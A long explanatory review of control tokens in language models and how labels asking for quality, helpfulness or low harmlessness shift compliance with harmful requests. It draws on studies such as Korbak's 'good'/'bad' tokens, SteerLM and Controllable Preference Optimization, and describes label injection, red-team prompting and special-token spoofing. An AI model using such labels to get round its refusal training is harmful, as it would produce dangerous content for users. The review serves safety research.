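# Control tokens that ask language models for quality or success, and their effect on safety behaviour

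## What control tokens are and how they change a model's output

A control token is a token or short fixed string that developers associate with some property of text while training a language model. Someone can later put it in the model's input to request text with that property. The property can be a topic, a style or a grade. To use grades, developers label each training text based on a rating from a scorer, which can be a classifier, reward model, test or person, and later ask the model for text of the top grade. A control token that represents a grade is a quality token. A goal token requests output that succeeds at a task or receives a high reward, and a hazard token marks harmful or dangerous text in the training data.

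Most deployed models have also been trained to decline harmful requests. A request for quality or success affects the same output as that training and can conflict with it. Asking for high marks might bring back answers that safety training discourages if the scorer rated those answers highly, or make the model safer than it is by default if the scorer rated them poorly. Basic probability theory shows why the effect depends so much on the scorer.

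### Language models and their training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt oss* lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it draws one, appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until these predictions fit an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. That text contains insults and falsehoods, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) starts from the premise that a model that has only learned to imitate will imitate those too.

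Developers therefore train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-token training on example prompts with the desired replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In use, the model also receives a system prompt, text that the developer or operator places before the user's message. The model's default behaviour is what it does when the user sends no special label or setting.

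### From scores to labels

The use of control tokens in language models goes back to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which cites earlier work that used similar codes, some of it in machine translation. The researchers trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text and put a "control code" in front of each stretch of text. Most codes named the source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. After training, the model continued the opening words "A knife" as a horror story under one code and as a product review under another.

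Amazon reviews came with star ratings, which also worked as codes. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. The stars measured how pleased the buyer was, so the one-star text is an unhappy review, not a badly written one. Labels with "quality" in their names likewise steer a model toward whatever their scorers measured.

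CTRL's codes came with the data, but when developers want a grade that the data lack, they have to produce it. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) describes the full method for doing this in work that aimed to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write less toxic text.

1. Score each text. They let the model continue some 85,000 prompts and sent the results to Perspective API, a Google service that rates text from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic).
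2. Turn the score into a label. They sorted the texts by score, cut the list into five equal groups and added a new token to the vocabulary for each group.
3. Train on label plus text. With the group's token in front of the prompt, they trained the model to predict the continuation in the ordinary way, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The toxic texts stayed in the training set under their own tokens.
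4. Supply the wanted label at inference. They put the top group's token in front of every new prompt.

Lu and colleagues ran this as a loop, using the top token to generate the next round of texts. Training reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Perspective API supplied both the training scores and these test results, which somewhat favours the method, but human raters also judged the new model's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in only 7%.

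Step 2 can be done in different ways. A scale of five equal groups is relative, so its top label means the best fifth of whatever the model happened to write. A simpler method is to set a threshold and use one label above it and another below, as in pretraining with "good" and "bad" tokens. The choice of threshold can matter a good deal. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) simulated a choice among 100 options. Ninety-nine had an average reward of 0.5 with widely scattered results, and one gave close to 0.9 nearly every time. When only fairly high rewards counted as "success", asking for success picked out the reliable option. When the threshold was higher still, most successes were lucky results from the other options, and asking for success gave worse results than not asking.

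Developers must also decide what the model should do without a label. CTRL always needs one. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used each document's web address as its label. When they left the address out, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that had been trained with addresses throughout scored 28.8 on a benchmark of science questions, compared with 42.7 for a conventionally trained model. They fixed this by dropping the addresses for the last tenth of training. One explanation, from *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), is that labelled training gives the model little practice at inferring the kind of text from the prompt alone. The model can still do this when the prompt is long, but a short prompt may not contain enough clues.

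Because the addresses were ordinary text, Gao and colleagues could invent one, factquizmaster.com, and get better answers to common-knowledge questions. Putting en.wikipedia.org in front of the prompt made the output less toxic. It had a smaller effect of the same kind on a model trained without address labels, presumably because web pages are full of addresses. Quality scores seem to help less with learning itself. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up pretraining, while quality scores brought no noticeable speed-up. Quality labels are instead useful for steering the finished model.

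### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Write x for the prompt, y for a reply and c for a label such as "high". A model that has learned its labelled data perfectly produces replies according to Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of the reply when the prompt comes with the label. On the right side, p(y | x) is the probability of the reply without the label, p(c | x, y) is the probability that the scorer would give this reply the label, and p(c | x) is the share of all replies to this prompt that would get it. The label therefore reweights the replies the model would give without it, making those with a better-than-average chance of getting the label more likely and those with a worse chance less likely.

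In a hypothetical example, a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses. A scorer that rates only helpfulness gives "high" to 80% of the compliant replies and 10% of the refusals. Compliant replies labelled "high" then make up 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 of all replies, and refusals labelled "high" make up 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Asking for "high" therefore raises compliance from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%.

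If the model, request and label stay the same but the scorer also rates safety, it might give "high" to 5% of the compliant replies and 70% of the refusals. Multiplying these rates by the shares of replies that comply (10%) and refuse (90%) gives 0.005 and 0.63, so compliance among replies labelled "high" falls to 0.005 / 0.635, or 0.8%.

The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two rates. The helpfulness scorer is eight times as likely to give "high" to a compliant reply as to a refusal, so asking for "high" raises the odds of compliance from 1:9 to 8:9. A scorer that is equally likely to give "high" to both leaves compliance at 10%, whether it gives "high" often or rarely. Russo describes a similar case with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A model that initially chose evenly between them picks the better one only 50.5% of the time when asked for success.

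The size of the increase also depends on the default compliance rate. If refusal training had already lowered that rate to 0.1%, the helpfulness scorer's "high" token would raise it only to 0.8%. A developer who measured only the default would still underestimate the risk by a factor of eight.

Russo also proved that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, and described the method as conservative because it puts little weight on actions that were already rare. Both results hold in the example, where the share of replies that earn "high" under the helpfulness scorer rises from 17% to 43%. But success here means a "high" score from that scorer, so the extra compliance with a harmful request counts as an improvement.

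*Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) rewrites the same rule for individual tokens. The label multiplies each next token's probability by the chance of ending up with that label after the token, divided by the chance before it. In the example, if the first word settles whether the reply will comply, a word that begins an answer raises the chance of a "high" label from 17% to 80%, so the label multiplies that word's probability by 4.7. A word that begins a refusal lowers the chance to 10%, so the label cuts that word's probability by about 40%. Later words change the chance much less, so most of the label's effect on refusal comes at the start of the reply.

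Reinforcement learning reweights a model's outputs in a closely related way. Korbak shows that the usual form, which penalises the model for straying from its starting point, aims at the original probabilities multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. A control token multiplies them by p(c | x, y) instead. Reinforcement learning builds the reweighting into the model for everyone, whereas a control token lets whoever writes the input choose it.

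All these figures assume that the trained model matches the probabilities exactly, but real models only approximate them. For text generation, Russo bounds the error in the success rate by the square root of half the excess training loss, so an excess of 0.02 per reply allows an error of at most 10 percentage points. This bound applies to the average over prompts, so the error on harmful requests could be larger if they are a small share of the prompts. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to models that condition on a return (the total reward of a run), and finds that its guarantees weaken as the requested outcome gets rarer in the training data. If the label "high" almost never preceded a harmful request in training, the model has to extrapolate from other prompts,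 and Bayes' rule predicts its behaviour poorly.

Refusal training can further weaken the connection between a model's behaviour with labels and its default behaviour. The rule relates the two only where the same data shaped both. If developers train a model with labels first and then teach it refusals on prompts without labels, they change its default behaviour. The rule doesn't determine whether those refusals carry over to prompts that start with a label, so finding out requires a test.

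### How a label reaches the model

A label can do harm only if someone can put it in the model's input. The most direct way is to type it into the message. A product, or the programming interface (API) through which other software calls the model, can also offer the label as an option, so that the user picks a value from a menu and never sees the text the model receives. An operator who builds a service on the model can write the label into the system prompt, where it applies to every user of that service. Finally, the serving software, which assembles the full input and runs the model, can insert a label automatically. If a provider attaches the top quality token to every request this way, users get the labelled behaviour by default.

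These routes can overlap. In gpt-oss, the amount of reasoning depends on a line such as "Reasoning: high" in the system message, which outranks all other messages when instructions conflict (OpenAI, 2025). What people usually call the system prompt goes into a separate "developer" message, one rank below. Few callers write the reasoning line themselves. vLLM is a widely used serving program, and its *harmony utils* accepts "high", "medium" or "low" as an option and builds the system message from it.

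Typing a control token's label may have no effect, because the tokenizer, the program that turns text into token numbers, may treat the label as ordinary text. Many control tokens are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of wording. Chat models use other special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The marker that opens the assistant's turn is token 32001, but if the tokenizer treats the same characters as ordinary text, they become six other tokens.

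The two versions look identical on the screen, but the model receives different input. Each token number has its own list of learned values, and training attached the requested property to the values of the reserved token. The six ordinary tokens have different values, which reflect their meaning in everyday text. A typed label that contains the word "good" might therefore still influence the model a little, as any wording in a prompt can, but without the effect that training gave to the reserved token.

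Operators cannot assume this protection is in place. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation, the company's widely used software library keeps special tokens whole by default and splits them only if the developer turns on an option. Willison notes that many systems fail to separate a user's text from the real markers. Splitting also doesn't prevent users from copying labels that were plain text from the start, such as a web address or "Reasoning: high", although the copy may have a weaker effect because it sits inside the user's message and not where training placed it. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine controls the entire input, including reserved tokens.

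## Pretraining with "good" and "bad" tokens

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment on quality tokens in pretraining, which was small by later standards. Its models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Even the small models that Gao and colleagues later trained on text labelled with web addresses were mostly trained on 160 billion. Korbak's models could only continue a text and had no assistant or refusal training, so the experiment shows how a label affects plain imitation but leaves open how it affects refusals.

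### Labelling sentence by sentence

The researchers set three tasks, each with its own scorer. For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal data, a program called Scrubadub searched each sentence for details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. For code, a checker counted the violations of PEP8, the standard Python style guide, in each line.

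Korbak and colleagues put a "good" token in front of each sentence or line that met the threshold and a "bad" token in front of every other one. CTRL had put one control code in front of a long stretch of text, but they found that labelling single sentences worked substantially better. They left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no loss of safety.

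The thresholds differed widely between tasks. In the personal-data and code tasks, one detected violation was enough for "bad". In the toxicity task, a sentence got "good" only if Detoxify estimated its chance of being toxic at below roughly 0.06%. One of the researchers explained in the comments on their LessWrong announcement, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), that only about 5% of sentences got "good". The rest got "bad", including a great many that nobody would object to.

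They compared these labels with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores:

- Filtering. They dropped documents with poor average scores and trained on the best quarter four times over.
- Unlikelihood training. The model learned high-scoring sentences in the usual way. On low-scoring ones, training pushed down the probability of each token that occurred.
- Reward-weighted regression. All the text stayed in without labels, but each sentence counted in proportion to exp(R/β), where R is its score and β is a constant.
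- Advantage-weighted regression. This works the same way, except that the weight depends on how far the score exceeds the model's own estimate of it.

### Toxicity, attacks and capabilities

Korbak and colleagues tested the labelled model by prompting it with "good" and generating 4,096 short texts. Detoxify gave these an average toxicity of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for texts from a model with ordinary pretraining. The same classifier supplied the labels and the test scores, which makes the method look better than it is, but a thirteenfold drop is still large. Because the classifier measured only toxicity, "good" meant harmless in this experiment.

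Labels gave the best overall balance between safety and similarity to GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model used as the benchmark for general ability. Filtering came first or second on safety in every task and beat labels on code style, but it reduced general ability the most in the code and personal-data tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair to filtering, because it removed whole documents while labels marked single sentences.

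The two regression methods achieved little. For toxicity, R was minus the probability that a sentence was toxic, and β was 1 in the reward-weighted version. The weights therefore ranged only from 1 for the cleanest sentence to 0.37 for the most toxic, so the model still learned from the most toxic sentences. Unlikelihood training cut toxicity sharply but greatly reduced the model's ability, and it barely helped with code style or personal data.

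Later work gives some support for keeping the bad text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on mixtures with different shares of toxic text. More toxic data made the raw models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to separate from other features inside the model, so techniques for suppressing it afterwards did less harm to general ability.

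Korbak and colleagues then attacked their models with prompts written by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. In each of ten rounds, it wrote 20 new prompts imitating earlier ones that had drawn bad replies. After the last round, the labelled model still did up to ten times better than the standard one on toxicity and personal data. The most effective prompts against the standard model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the labelled model. But the scores kept getting worse each round, without levelling off. On code style, the worst prompt was worse for the labelled model (0.71) than for the standard one (0.41).

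The attacker could change only the prompt. The researchers always put "good" in front of the prompt and prevented the model from writing "bad", so these figures don't measure what happens when an attacker controls the label.

Labelling did little harm to general ability on ordinary text. The labelled models were slightly better than the standard ones at predicting the last word of a passage. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that requires some further training, the model trained with toxicity labels averaged 71.4 and the one trained with personal-data labels 72.5, against 72.1 for standard pretraining. On HumanEval, which checks whether generated programs work, the labelled model did worse than the standard one, and filtering did better than labelling. The code labels were based on style, which doesn't show whether a program works.

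Labels also worked better when they were introduced earlier. The researchers took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of their pretraining and switched to labelled text for the rest. In the personal-data task, where lower scores are better, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels only near the end. The attacker needed ten rounds to push the fully labelled model to the score a fine-tuned model reached after one.

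In the LessWrong post, the researchers suggest that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than unlearning bad behaviour, but admit they lack strong evidence for this. A more mundane explanation for part of the gap is that adding two new tokens to a trained model disrupted it for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shortest fine-tuning run. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, the usual way of training assistants, because the researchers' attempts at it gave poor results. They expected labelled pretraining to reduce the need for reinforcement learning, not to replace it.

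### What the "bad" token brings out

Since a label preceded nearly every sentence in training, the model learned to predict labels along with words. It could finish a "good" sentence, write "bad" and then produce a bad sentence. Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of "bad" to zero at every step. For toxicity and personal data, they also blocked "good", so the only label was the one at the start of the text. For code, they let the model write "good" before each new line and deleted the tokens afterwards.

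The blocking is essential to the method. Because 95% of the sentences in the toxicity data were labelled "bad", an unblocked model would probably have switched labels within a few sentences. The safety figures therefore apply to the model combined with software that controls its labels, not to the model alone.

The paper reports no measurements for the "bad" token. When a reader of the LessWrong post asked about it, one of the researchers replied, without giving figures, that models given "bad" tended to write toxic text, but not always, because the label covered 95% of sentences. The researchers also had not systematically compared the models' abilities under the two labels, so it is unknown whether models were less capable with "good" than with "bad".

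Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of what a measurement would have found. A label that fits 95% of sentences can make any one of them at most 1/0.95 times as likely, an increase of about 5%. In a perfectly trained model, then, "bad" would mostly undo the benefit of "good" and would hardly make an opening sentence more toxic than an ordinary model's. The stricter labels in the personal-data task are more worrying. There, "bad" marked exactly those sentences in which the scorer had found a name, an address or a phone number, so asking for "bad" would mean asking for such details.

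One commenter proposed deleting the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the model's parameters before release, so that anyone who wanted to use it would first have to rediscover its learned values. One of the researchers thought developers could also block the corresponding direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), but neither reported testing their suggestion.

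### Labels that anyone can type

The same researchers said, when asked, that they weren't sure whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters. A 2023 paper from NVIDIA, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, partly answers this question. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues trained models with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters and wrote their labels as ordinary text.

They cut the training data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. Samples at 0.5 or above counted as toxic, about 4% of the total, and those below 0.1 counted as non-toxic, about 35%. One version put "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1" in front of the text. The other used a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Most samples got no label.

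Across the models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the non-toxic sentence reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 by an average of 61%. Replacing the toxic samples with clean ones reduced it by only 17%. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 70% and 20%, so the benefit did not shrink in the larger model. The numeric labels worked less well, with a reduction of 54%. Coarse labels worked better than precise ones in one smaller comparison, where two fixed values cut the chance by 36% and exact scores to two decimal places cut it by only 7%.

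Most of the benefit disappeared without the non-toxic sentence. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that adding it improved the reduction in toxicity by 54 percentage points, which leaves a reduction of only about 7% without it. An operator who forgot the sentence would have had something close to an ordinary model, even though the training was meant to make it safer.

They did not test the toxic label. They acknowledge that it would make the model produce toxic text and say only that this is not its intended use. The possible increase is much larger than for Korbak's "bad" token, because a label that fits only 4% of samples can make a toxic passage up to 24 times as likely. The label is also ordinary English, so any user can type it.

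In January 2025, Gao and colleagues repeated Korbak's toxicity test with the Wikipedia address. With the address in front, their labelled model was several times less toxic than a standard model given no label.

They also tried boards.4chan.org, the address of a forum known for offensive content, but only on multiple-choice questions. The address lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points on four tests, compared with using no address. They published no toxicity score for it. So all three studies measured the effect of the label that should make a model safer, but none measured how much harm the opposite label does.

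Gao and colleagues found that the addresses still steered their model after a final stage of training without them, which suggests that labels can keep their effect through later training. But that stage did not train the model to ignore labels. Refusal training, which they did not study, might have a different effect.

A further experiment replaced each address with a random string, and the model learned just as efficiently. The label only had to group the documents and didn't need any meaning of its own. This result concerns the speed of learning, but if it also holds for steering, a random-looking string could make the model write in the style of a toxic website, and nobody reading the prompt would notice.

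### Dearnaley's proposal for many labels

Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, built a far more ambitious plan on Korbak's results. "P(DOOM)" is his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Classifiers would tag the beginning and end of passages in the pretraining data that show deceit, power-seeking, criminality, anger, sexual content and other behaviours. Developers could then ban some tags and make others more or less likely, depending on the product. For example, they would ban the "angry" tag in a customer-service system but allow it in a program for writing novels.

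The banned tags would also provide a warning. Before the software sets a tag's probability to zero, it can record the original value. If the probability of "deceit" rises during a conversation, something is pushing the model towards deceit, perhaps a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around safety measures. Recording the probability would take almost no extra computation, since the model calculates it anyway.

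A tag must be rare to work as a warning. A "bad" token on 95% of sentences would signal a warning almost constantly. A hazard token used only on harmful text, as in the later Safety Pretraining project, works better.

Dearnaley expected the labelling to be feasible because the classifier only has to catch deceit by people who wrote long ago and had no reason to fool it. If developers instead train a model against a classifier, the model may learn to deceive more subtly. He also estimated that running GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, over an entire training set would cost less than training a new model on it.

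Dearnaley's claims for blocking go further than the evidence. He wrote that if the model cannot produce the "bad" tag, no character who intends harm will ever appear in its output. But Korbak and colleagues blocked "bad" throughout their attacks, and the attacker still found prompts that drew toxic replies. Blocking a tag prevents the text it marks only to the extent that training has linked the two, and an unusual prompt can weaken that link. Dearnaley himself lists skilled jailbreaks as an unsolved problem, since classifiers of this kind are hard to protect against deliberately chosen inputs.

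The proposal ends with tags purely for quality, which Dearnaley suggests to win over developers who care only about capabilities. They would record the writer's estimated IQ, level of education and amount of editing. A user could ask for edited text by someone with a postdoctoral education and an IQ between 145 and 160, or even between 175 and 180 if the model can extrapolate that far. Very few documents would carry the highest tag, and the guarantees for conditioning are weakest for rare labels. An IQ tag also would not distinguish a brilliant vaccine paper from a brilliant plan for a poison, so the bans on harmful behaviours would have to provide all the safety.

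One commenter asked why developers shouldn't simply classify the model's output and penalise deceit there. Dearnaley replied that they should do both, and pointed to Korbak's finding that labels work better in pretraining than in fine-tuning. That finding doesn't resolve the objection, because Korbak and colleagues compared the two stages of training and did not test a filter on the finished output.

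Another commenter objected that a model barred from "bad" text couldn't explain why something is bad or warn anyone about it. Dearnaley answered that the classifier should tag a lie but not an honest report that someone else has lied. He thought GPT-4 could already make such distinctions, but his plan needs a classifier to make them consistently across a whole training set, for every behaviour on the list. The categories also need to exist in advance, and he doubted the approach would extend to systems much more intelligent than people, which might invent kinds of misbehaviour that no human text contains.

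The most serious objection was that the plan builds a switch for bad behaviour into the model. A software bug or anyone with a leaked copy could turn it on. Dearnaley agreed that it would be unwise to release the parameters of a model with a working "criminality" tag. He suggested that developers might first train a second model to imitate the original with the tag permanently off, although that model would be bad at writing crime fiction. He still saw a use for the switch inside a well-secured laboratory, where researchers could trigger a particular kind of misbehaviour and test their safeguards against it.

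## SteerLM and other models whose users set the scores

Korbak and colleagues pretrained models that could only continue a text, under a label that was either good or bad. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to assistants that answer questions. Its models take seven labels at once, each a score the user can set separately. The NVIDIA researchers offered this as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning.

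### The four steps of SteerLM

The ratings came from Open Assistant, a public collection of 48,800 conversations in which volunteers had rated the replies. Dong and colleagues used seven of its 13 ratings: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They left out hate speech and personal information because they never wanted a model to produce either. They kept toxicity and violence because a video game writer might need an unpleasant character.

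1. Train a model to predict ratings. It reads a prompt and a reply and writes out the seven ratings on a scale from 0 to 9, as a line of text that begins, for example, "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
2. Rate the data. The researchers ran this model over Open Assistant and over 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset without such ratings. Using one model for everything also evened out the differences between strict and lenient volunteers.
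3. Fine-tune with the ratings attached. A fresh copy of the base model learned to write each reply after seeing the prompt and the line of ratings. Bad replies stayed in the data, with bad ratings.
4. Bootstrap from the model's own samples. The researchers collected every combination of ratings in the data that had quality at 9, and let the model answer training prompts under combinations drawn at random. The model from step 1 rated the answers, and the assistant then trained on them with the ratings they had actually earned.

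At inference, quality and helpfulness are set to 9 and everything else to 0. On 80 general questions, GPT-4 scored the 43-billion-parameter version at 104% of ChatGPT 3.5's score. Without any ratings in training, the figure was 80%. Adding the volunteers' ratings raised it to 96%, while bootstrapping added only the last half a point. SteerLM's answers were 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, but human raters also preferred SteerLM's.

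Even a harmless setting such as the humour score can determine whether the model answers at all. With humour at 6 or below, including the default of 0, the model said it didn't know any jokes when asked for one. At 9 it told one, so the default had hidden an ability the model already had.

Dong and colleagues tested different toxicity settings on 100 opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke an Anthropic model and had drawn especially bad replies. They measured the toxicity of the answers with Perspective API. It averaged 0.063 at the default setting of 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9, compared with 0.066 for ChatGPT 3.5. The highest setting raised toxicity by almost two thirds, though it remained low.

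Perspective API looks for abusive language, so polite instructions for a burglary would pass. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the model complies with harmful requests. Dong and colleagues also varied only toxicity and did not compare high and low quality scores on harmful prompts, so the effect of asking for quality can only be guessed from the design. Step 4 is a little worrying because it used every combination with quality at 9, including any with high toxicity.

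### How safety dropped out of the ratings

Later versions of SteerLM had fewer safety scores. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 37,000 replies rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They added quality, creativity, humour and toxicity from Open Assistant but dropped violence and inappropriateness. By default, they set creativity, humour and toxicity to 0 and everything else to 4. They also dropped the bootstrapping step, which had helped little.

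*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the next dataset, which has only the five ratings from helpfulness to verbosity. The guidelines required annotators to flag unsafe content, but there is no separate score for safety. A model trained on these ratings can learn about safety only through what the annotators thought helpful.

How much a scorer learns about safety from these ratings can vary greatly between datasets. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B as a scorer on HelpSteer and, separately, on HelpSteer2, which has five ratings with the same names. They tested both scorers on RewardBench, which measures how often a scorer prefers the better of two replies. On the safety questions, the scorer trained on HelpSteer was right 56.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the one trained on HelpSteer2 was right 92.8% of the time. The researchers had not expected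 the good result, and suggest that helpful replies tend to be safe.

These figures describe the scorers, and nobody measured how assistants trained on the scorers' labels handle harmful requests. But if those assistants follow Bayes' rule, asking for high helpfulness should favour safe replies far more strongly when the labels came from the second scorer.

### Why SteerLM could ignore the requested scores

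The original fine-tuning only teaches the model to predict replies that are already in the data. It doesn't check whether a new reply earns the scores the user asked for. If the prompt alone makes the reply easy to predict, the model can learn to ignore the scores. Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*, call this shortcut a backdoor. They try to prevent it by training only on prompts for which they have several replies with very different scores, so that the prompt alone no longer determines the reply.

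SteerLM 2.0, which the HelpSteer2 researchers introduced, checks the model's own replies against a target. The target comes from Bayes' rule, with the requested ratings, a, as the label. An ordinary fine-tuned model supplies P(y | x), the reply's probability without the label, and the scorer supplies P(a | x, y). Since it predicts a single number for each rating, the researchers spread that number over the neighbouring values to get a probability. The original SteerLM model, Q′, then writes ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts. Each reply i gets two weights, where Q is the model in training:

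w = P(a | x, yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

b = Q(yᵢ | a, x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

Both sets of weights are scaled to add up to 1 over the ten replies, so they give the share each reply should have and the share it has under the current model. Training makes a reply more likely if it should have 30% but has 10%, and less likely if those figures are reversed. The original method did not make replies less likely for missing the requested scores.

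However, the researchers applied this to only one request, which set helpfulness, correctness and coherence to 4 and complexity and verbosity to 2. They say the method should in theory work for many combinations, but they wanted good default answers. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several requirements, rose from 8.17 to 8.28 out of 10. Scores on two other general benchmarks did not improve. SteerLM 2.0 is therefore better evidence that the method can produce a good default than that users can adjust the scores freely.

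A model that follows the scores more closely is also not necessarily safer. The more exactly it follows Bayes' rule, the more its behaviour depends on which responses the scorer rated highly. In the earlier example, a helpfulness scorer raised compliance from 10% to 47%.

### Setting harmlessness low or helpfulness high

When a model has separate scores for quality and harmlessness, a user can ask for a reply that is both competent and harmful. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, trained such a model from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Users can set scores for any or all of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with labels such as "Helpfulness: 5".

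They began with supervised fine-tuning on replies with their scores attached, much as in SteerLM. They then adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In ordinary DPO, the preferred reply doesn't depend on any label. Guo and colleagues let the label decide. If the user leaves a score open, a higher rating counts in a reply's favour. If the user sets it, the reply loses points for missing the target:

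g = −λ|p − c|

Here p is the reply's rating, c is the requested value and λ is a constant. In the safety data, GPT-4 had rated harmful replies 0 and harmless ones 1. When the label in front of the prompt requests 0, a harmful reply gets 0 points and a refusal gets −λ, so training favours the harmful reply if the two are otherwise equal.

The researchers tested harmlessness on 200 prompts from HackAPrompt, a competition in tricking models into misbehaving. GPT-4 scored the safety of each reply out of 10.

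| Training of the model | Harmlessness set low | Harmlessness set high |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with scores attached | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| The same, then ordinary DPO | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| The same, then DPO that depends on the label | 1.6 | 7.6 |

A model with ordinary fine-tuning and no labels scored 2.6. So the low setting in the last row removed slightly more safety than the training had added.

The middle row is the most relevant to whether later safety training can override a label. Ordinary DPO left the model about equally safe at both settings of the harmlessness label, so the label had practically stopped working. Gao and colleagues' web addresses, by contrast, kept their effect through later training. The DPO finding is a single result on a small model, and the researchers treat it as a drawback because they were looking for ways to keep the labels working.

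They also measured how asking for helpfulness affects safety. With only "Helpfulness: 5" in front of the prompt, the model scored 3.4 on harmlessness, compared with 5.3 with only "Honesty: 5" and 7.3 with only "Harmlessness: 5". A model trained with ordinary DPO on the same data scored 5.1, so asking for helpfulness alone gave less safe replies than conventional training. The comparison lacks the same model without any label, which would show how much of the difference comes from the request itself.

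Conversely, setting "Harmlessness: 5" lowered the helpfulness score on MT-Bench from 7.1 to 4.1. The paper's headline result is an average of 7.7 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but each of the three scores comes from the run with the matching label, and none of those settings achieved that average on its own.

Guo and colleagues also give an example of a plain dangerous question, unlike HackAPrompt's trick prompts. They asked how to hide money from the police. With helpfulness and honesty set to 5, the model listed offshore accounts, shell companies and cryptocurrencies. When they added "Harmlessness: 5", it advised against hiding money and suggested legal tax planning. The first answer required no jailbreak, though a single example is weak evidence.

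### Adding the scores to a model that already refuses

Guo and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, which had no safety training. Tuan and colleagues instead started with LLaMA2-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained extensively for safety, and set out to make its safety adjustable again. They needed no new human data, because the model wrote several replies to each prompt and the reward models from its original training scored them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these replies, with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

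Their simplest measure is how often a higher requested safety score leads to a reply that the reward model rates as safer, where chance is 50%. Putting the labels into the prompt without any training gave 48%, so the labels had no effect on their own. Supervised fine-tuning gave 72%, or 73% with an extra penalty for replies that fit the wrong label, and reinforcement learning gave 89%. When the replies were rated by reward models that had not been used in training, the two supervised versions scored only about 61%, so part of the apparent control was specific to the reward models used in training.

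The effect was modest but hard to attribute to weak safety training, because the figure was almost the same, at 74%, when the researchers started from the version of LLaMA2 without chat training. Together with the DPO result, this suggests that the order of training matters a great deal, because later preference training can remove a label's effect and later training with labels can make a safe model adjustable. But nobody has tried both orders on the same model.

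Helpful but unsafe replies were rare in Tuan and colleagues' data, because the model had learned to avoid them. This is the most dangerous combination a user could request, and the model had the fewest examples of it to learn from. An average over all prompts can't show how well the model would fulfil such a request.

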